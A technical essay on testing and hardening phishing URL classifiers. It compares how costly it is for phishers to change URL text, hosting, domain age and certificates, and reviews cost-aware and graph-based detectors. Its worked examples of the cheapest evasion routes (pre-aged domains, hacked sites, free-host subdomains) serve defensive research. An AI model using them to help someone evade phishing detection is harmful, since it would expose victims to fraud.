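Testing the retrained classifier on new URLs from the method used in retraining would show whether the retraining worked at all. URLs from a second method, not used in retraining, would be closest to what a phisher with a new idea would send. A language model could generate them, but confirmed phishing URLs from later months would be better because someone has checked their labels. All URLs on one registered domain should stay on the same side of the train/test split.

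A test of retraining should also let the attacker respond to the retrained classifier. *Mitigating Adversarial Gray-Box Attacks Against Phishing Detectors* (Apruzzese and Subrahmanian, 2022) varies its attacks according to how much the attacker knows about the detector, and a URL test could do the same. One attacker might get none of the classifier's verdicts, another 100, another 10,000, and a fourth might have the model itself. Every URL they submit would have to be valid, and every new name would have to be available to register. The developers could retrain the classifier after each attack and let the attackers try again, to see whether the evasion rate settles at a low level or rises again each time.

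Researchers testing a retrained classifier should set its threshold on ordinary benign URLs, at a false-positive rate such as 0.01%, and reset it after each round of retraining because the scores will shift. About a million benign URLs would be enough to measure that rate to within 20%. The test also needs the URLs of genuine login pages from every brand the attackers imitate. There would be too few of these to measure a rate of 0.01%, but the number flagged would show whether retraining had made the classifier treat brand names as a sign of phishing.

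The original and retrained classifiers should be compared at the same false-positive rate, both on crafted URLs whose methods or brands were not in the retraining data and on ordinary phishing URLs. Retraining is useful if the new version catches more of the unfamiliar crafted URLs without missing more ordinary phishing. If it improves only on the familiar methods and brands, developers would have to retrain it whenever phishers changed either one, which costs phishers only the price of a domain name.

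## Which signals cost an attacker most to change?

Retraining helps a classifier catch changes it has already seen, but a phisher can respond with a different one. Some signals may be harder to change than the text of a URL, such as the domain's registration date, the network that hosts its server, and the issuer of its certificate. A detector that uses these records is no longer purely lexical, and they help only if a phisher finds them harder to change than the URL.

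### Manipulation cost

A phisher whose URL triggers a detector can alter the attack and try again. The manipulation cost is what the alteration takes in money, time and lost deception. Evasion pays if at least one workable alteration scores below the threshold and costs less than the attack would earn:

$$\min_{x'\in R,\; s(x')<\tau}\big[\,m(x')+w\,t(x')+\ell(x')\,G\,\big]<G$$

Here $x'$ is an altered version of the attack, $R$ is the set of versions that meet the realizability constraints, $s$ is the detector's score and $\tau$ is its threshold. The alteration costs $m$ and delays the attack by $t$ days, and each day of delay costs $w$. $G$ is what the attack would earn if nothing blocked it, and $\ell$ is the share of those earnings lost because the altered version fools fewer people.

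Suppose an attack would earn $1,000. A new domain name that costs $12 and fools a tenth fewer people costs the phisher $112, counting the $100 in lost earnings, so it is worth buying. Because the formula takes the cheapest alteration that works, a signal that is expensive to change doesn't protect anyone if the phisher can get below the threshold by changing cheaper ones.

### Four groups of signals

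The first group of signals comes from the URL string. *Know Your Phish* (Marchal, Saari and colleagues, 2015) separates the registered domain, which a phisher has to buy from a registrar, from the parts the phisher can write freely. Changing the free parts costs nothing and takes minutes. A new registered domain costs about $1 to $12 a year, based on prices that Sabir and colleagues found in 2020 and Lim and colleagues found in 2025, which is too little to stop many phishers. Removing the brand name from the address can hurt the phisher far more than these fees, especially in a text message, where the victim reads the address.

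Hosting signals include the server's IP address, the network it belongs to and the name servers that answer lookups for the domain. *Cost-Aware Robust Tree Ensembles for Security Applications* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2019) ranks a new domain as cheaper than renting and maintaining a new server. The ranking is based on expert judgement and gives no prices. It puts the highest cost on spreading malicious pages over more "bulletproof" servers, whose owners ignore complaints. A phisher can use ordinary servers instead, but the hosting company may remove the page sooner.

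In the CURL-IP paper, Tian and colleagues argue that IP addresses are more stable than text, since an address may have a record of abuse or serve more than 100 phishing domains. Their own data suggest that the network alone is weak evidence. The network range most common among malicious URLs accounts for 18% of them but also 10% of benign ones, so a malicious URL is only about 1.9 times as likely as a benign one to be in that range.

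Registration signals include the domain's age, its registrar and signs of bulk registration. A phisher can't backdate a registration, so they must wait for a domain to age or obtain an older one. Allagan, Elbakary and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness, Cost, and Attack-Surface Concentration in Phishing Detection*, treat this as mostly infeasible, citing an earlier measurement in which the median phishing campaign lasted under 21 hours and 95% ended within 72 hours.

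Phishers can get around a check on domain age by registering names well before they use them. A phisher who buys names every week and leaves each one unused for a month has a steady supply of month-old names after the first month. The wait adds no fee because registration is paid by the year. The main risk is that somebody notices a name containing a brand before the phisher uses it. An old name isn't necessarily safe either, since most of the abusive combosquatting names that Kintis and colleagues tracked stayed in DNS records for years.

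An attacker can change registrar with little effort, but to hide a bulk purchase they have to spread it over several companies and days. Hiding one became easier in May 2018. Until then, anyone could often look up a registrant's name and email address and find other domains with the same details. Registrars hid most of this information when the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation took effect. Registration dates, registrars and name servers stayed public, so outsiders now have to link a phisher's domains through those.

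The fourth group is certificates, which let a browser encrypt its connection to a site. The issuer normally checks only that the applicant controls the domain. When certificates cost money and took some paperwork, a site without one was more suspicious. Free, automated issuers such as Let's Encrypt removed most of that expense and paperwork, and Allagan and colleagues count a new certificate among the changes that take less than a day. A certificate's age is also weak evidence, because free ones usually last 90 days and legitimate sites renew them often.

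Public certificate logs are more useful. Issuers add new certificates to these logs, which anyone can search, and Kintis and colleagues downloaded about 271 million entries from them in 2017. If a phisher gets a certificate for `examplebank-verify.example`, the bank can find the name there, possibly before any victim receives the link. The phisher can avoid this by leaving the bank's name out of the domain, or by using a hosting service whose own certificate covers every customer's subdomain.

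The table gives rough estimates for a phisher who registers a domain.

| Signal | Money | Time | Lost deception |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subdomain, path and query | none | minutes | small, unless the brand name has to go |
| Registered domain | about $1 to $12 a year | under a day | large if victims read the address and the brand name has to go |
| IP address and network | rent for another server | hours to days | none, but the page may disappear sooner |
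| Domain age | usually within the yearly fee | weeks or months, avoidable by buying ahead | none |
| Registrar and bulk pattern | small | some extra work | none |
| Certificate issuer | none for a free one | minutes | none |
| Brand name in certificate logs | price of another name | under a day | same as dropping the brand from the domain |

Domain age takes the most time to change, and the brand name costs the most deception. Neither costs much money.

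### Good values from somebody else's site

A phisher who breaks into `oakstreetbakery.example` gets good values in all four groups at once. The name has nothing to do with a bank, the registration may be years old, the server sits among ordinary small businesses and the certificate is genuine. However, the phisher has to find or buy a way in and can't choose the host name, and the owner may remove the page at any time.

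The costs of changing the four groups of signals therefore add up for a newly registered domain but not for a hacked site. If ageing a domain costs $300 and moving to a better network costs $20, an attacker with a new domain pays $320 to get past a detector that checks both. An attacker who buys access to one hacked site pays a single price to get past both checks.

A subdomain at a free hosting service can be cheaper still. `examplebank-help.freesites.example` has the service's age, address and certificate, and the attacker can still put the bank's name in it. A detector shouldn't count the service's age in the subdomain's favor. The Public Suffix List, which Marchal and colleagues use to find the registered part of a name, also includes many hosting services, so a detector can use it to treat each customer's subdomain as a separate site. However, the date the customer opened the account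 is normally private.

### One attack through all four groups

Suppose a phisher uses `examplebank-verify.example`, registered yesterday, and a detector adds points for each suspicious signal. It adds 3 points because the bank's name appears outside the bank's own domain, 2 because the server's address also hosts known phishing, 3 because the domain is under 30 days old, and 1 because the bank's name is in a certificate log. The total is 9, so the detector flags the URL, as it does any that scores 5 or more.

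A better server costs $20, a new domain name costs $12 and each day of delay costs $10. Dropping the bank's name halves the earnings. Moving to a hacked site also halves them, and access to the site costs $100.

| Phisher's change | Points left | Cost if the attack would earn $1,000 | Cost if it would earn $300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the bank's name | 5, flagged | no use | no use |
| Wait 30 days | 6, flagged | no use | no use |
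| Move server and wait 30 days | 4 | $320 | $320 |
| Move server and drop the bank's name | 3 | $532 | $182 |
| Use a hacked site | 0 | $600 | $250 |

Both phishers still make a profit. The one with the larger attack does better by waiting 30 days, because keeping the bank's name in the URL is worth more than the delay costs. The one with the smaller attack does better by dropping the name, because waiting would cost more than the attack would earn.

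A phisher who bought a spare domain a month ago doesn't have to wait. That domain and the better server cost $32, a tenth of the $320 in the table. The defender could give 5 points for the bank's name alone, so that waiting would no longer work. The larger attack would then have to drop the bank's name, at a cost of $532, and would earn less than half as much as before. But the detector would also flag every legitimate site with the bank's name in its address.

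### Detectors built around cost

Accuracy on ordinary data doesn't show which signals are hard for an attacker to change. In their decision-tree experiment, Xu and colleagues found that the features that caused the most misses when manipulated were largely different from those that standard feature selection would choose. A developer who keeps the most accurate features may overlook the ones an attacker will use.

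Allagan and colleagues measured the minimum cost of evading four kinds of classifier. Their dataset had 11,055 sites with 30 features per site, each marked as suspicious, neutral or legitimate. Changing a surface feature, such as certificate status, from suspicious to legitimate cost 2 units, and the same change to domain age cost 8. A program then searched for the lowest-cost set of changes that would reverse each correct phishing verdict.

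The median evasion cost was 2 units for all four classifiers, although each had an area under the curve of at least 0.979. Three low-cost features accounted for about 80% or more of the changes. An infrastructure-leaning set of eight features still had a median of 2 because it included the certificate. When the researchers ruled out making infrastructure features look fully legitimate, 17% to 19% of sites could no longer evade the more complex models that used such feature sets.

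The paper concludes that the cost of changing features limits robustness, whatever the model. But its proof assumes that a certain share of sites can evade a classifier with one cheap change, and concludes only that at least that share can evade it cheaply. The proof therefore doesn't cover a classifier that ignores cheaply changed features. The agreement between four real classifiers is better evidence for the paper's conclusion.

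The figure of 2 may also be too low for some sites, because the program edited features one at a time. For example, one surface feature records whether the domain contains a hyphen, but removing the hyphen means registering another domain, which resets the domain's age. A real phisher has to change the site itself. *PhishLang* (2024) notes that editing feature values directly would require access inside the detector, which can be difficult and costly to get.

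Changing the site can still take little effort if the phisher chooses the changes well. *Raze to the Ground* (2023) describes edits to a page's code that don't change how the page looks or works. With 30 queries per attack, these edits completely evaded the detectors from *SpacePhish*. The detectors had lost little performance under the most realistic attacks in *SpacePhish* itself, so those results underestimated what a determined attacker could do.

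Chen, Wang and colleagues trained decision trees to account for how hard each feature is for an attacker to change. A tree sorts examples through a series of tests, such as whether a domain is under 30 days old. For each possible test, their algorithm finds the training examples that an attacker could move across the cutoff within a set limit, then places them on whichever side makes the test less useful. If phishers can remove hyphens freely, the algorithm rates a test for hyphens as worthless. If they can add only ten days to a domain's age, a 30-day cutoff still catches every phishing domain younger than 20 days.

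The test used URLs that spammers had posted on Twitter, with 25 features covering redirects, servers and accounts. The allowance for changing a feature is a percentage of its largest value, and it is smaller for features that cost more to change. The relative costs in the table are calculated from the published averages.

| Allowance for the cheapest features | Cost to evade, relative to ordinary trees | Spam URLs caught at 1% FPR |
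|---|---|---|
| none (ordinary training) | 1 | 99.7% |
| 8% | 9.9 | 96.1% |
| 12% | 10.6 | 79.5% |
| 20% | 6.4 | 82.1% |
| 28% | 4.3 | 75.4% |
| 32% | 3.4 | 69.1% |

The paper's main result is a 10.6-fold increase in evasion cost, but the trees with an 8% allowance are a better choice because they are almost as hard to evade and catch far more spam. Raising the allowance beyond 12% to prepare for a stronger attacker didn't help further, perhaps because too few useful splits remained. The paper measures cost as weighted changes in feature values, so a tenfold increase doesn't mean that a spammer would pay ten times as many dollars.

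In *Learning Security Classifiers with Verified Global Robustness Properties*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2021) collected 6,125 advertisements for Twitter accounts on an underground forum. Accounts with names of up to four characters cost $1,598 on average, compared with $298 for those with longer names. A similar survey of aged domains and hacked sites would give prices for the signals in this section.

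The paper's main contribution is a way to guarantee how a classifier responds to such features. One guarantee is monotonicity, which requires that raising feature $j$ alone never lowers the score $F$:

$$x_j\le x'_j\ \text{ and }\ x_i=x'_i\ \text{for all } i\ne j\;\Rightarrow\;F(x)\le F(x')$$

The reverse rule suits domain age: a domain's suspicion score should never rise as the domain gets older. Without this rule, a tree might treat 400-day-old domains as more suspicious than 200-day-old ones because the training data happened to include one batch of old phishing domains. During training, a program searches all possible inputs for a pair that breaks the rule, and the next round of training has to correct that pair. This repeats until no such pair exists.

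A second guarantee covers features that are easy to change. If the classifier is at least 98% sure that an example is malicious, changing such a feature must not make the classifier label it benign. The guarantee needs some inputs that a phisher can't easily change, so it can't do much for a purely lexical classifier. If a phisher could freely change every input at once, a confident malicious verdict on one URL would force the classifier to flag every other URL too.

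On the Twitter URLs, ordinary boosted trees caught 99.0% of spam and flagged 1.5% of benign URLs. The new classifier, with its guarantee for cheap features, caught 97.6% and flagged 5.4%. The guarantee covered only one changed feature at a time, although a real attacker could change several. Trees trained on the expensive features alone caught 79.9%, so the cheap ones were still worth including. Requiring monotonicity alone, using an existing boosted-tree tool, had little effect on accuracy: those trees caught 99.4% and flagged 1.7%.

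### Judging a URL by its neighbours

Some detectors use the links between sites. *Efficient Phishing URL Detection Using Graph-based Machine Learning and Loopy Belief Propagation* (2025) combines URL features with IP addresses and name servers, which it describes as harder to manipulate. It also describes an earlier network-based method as more resistant to phishing URLs that imitate legitimate ones.

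Belief propagation spreads suspicion through a graph whose nodes are URLs and the servers they use. Each node $i$ sends its neighbour $j$ a message about whether $j$ is malicious or benign:

$$m_{i\to j}(x_j)\propto\sum_{x_i}\phi_i(x_i)\,\psi(x_i,x_j)\prod_{k\in N(i)\setminus j}m_{k\to i}(x_i)$$

Here $\phi_i$ is the detector's estimate for node $i$ alone, $\psi$ gives how likely neighbours are to share a label, and the product combines the messages from $i$'s other neighbours. The nodes repeat this update until the messages stop changing. The "loopy" version also handles graphs with loops, but its result there is only approximate.

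Suppose the text of a new URL gives it a 30% probability of being phishing. Its server hosts two other URLs that are each 95% likely to be phishing, and $\psi$ is 0.8 for matching labels and 0.2 for different ones. Each of those URLs sends the server a message of 77% for phishing. Together, the messages give the server a 92% probability of phishing, and the server's message raises the new URL's probability to 56%.

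If the same server also hosts five URLs that are 95% likely to be benign, the new URL's probability of being malicious falls to 11%. A phisher gets the same advantage by moving to a busy shared server, without changing the URL. Linking URLs by server therefore works best against phishers who reuse their own servers to save money, since they would lose those savings by breaking the links.

### What these signals cost the defender

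Looking up records adds delay, and a browser can't wait long. It could cache the results for popular domains, but new phishing domains are the least likely to be cached. A mail service that can hold a message for a few seconds has more time for lookups. Le and colleagues designed PhishDef to need only the URL, partly so that it could run on the user's own device.

Lookups can also reveal which sites a person visits. Marchal and colleagues avoid this by keeping a fixed list of the million most popular domains on the device. Every other domain gets the rank 1,000,001, so a new legitimate shop and a new phishing site get the same rank.

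Records are often missing too. In the CURL-IP data, the counts of addresses by range cover about 75% of the malicious URLs and 83% of the benign ones. The rest may have had no recorded address or used IPv6. If a detector treats a missing record as suspicious, it will flag benign sites whenever a lookup fails. If it treats a missing record as harmless, phishers benefit whenever a record is slow to appear.

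Domain age shows the trade-off most clearly. Suppose half of phishing URLs but only 1% of benign ones are on domains under 30 days old. Flagging every young domain would give a false-positive rate of 1%, which is 100 times a browser's limit. A browser could instead raise an alarm only when URLTran flags the address and the domain is young. Among 10 million URLs at the 2019 base rate, URLTran alone would catch 174 phishing URLs and raise 1,000 false alarms. Adding the age rule would reduce these to about 87 and 10, so about 90% of alarms would be correct.

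This assumes that age and text are unrelated, which is probably too optimistic, since new businesses may choose names more like those phishers use. The rule would miss nearly all phishing on hacked sites. All of its false alarms would be on new sites, whose owners have few customers to vouch for them and can only wait for their domains to age.
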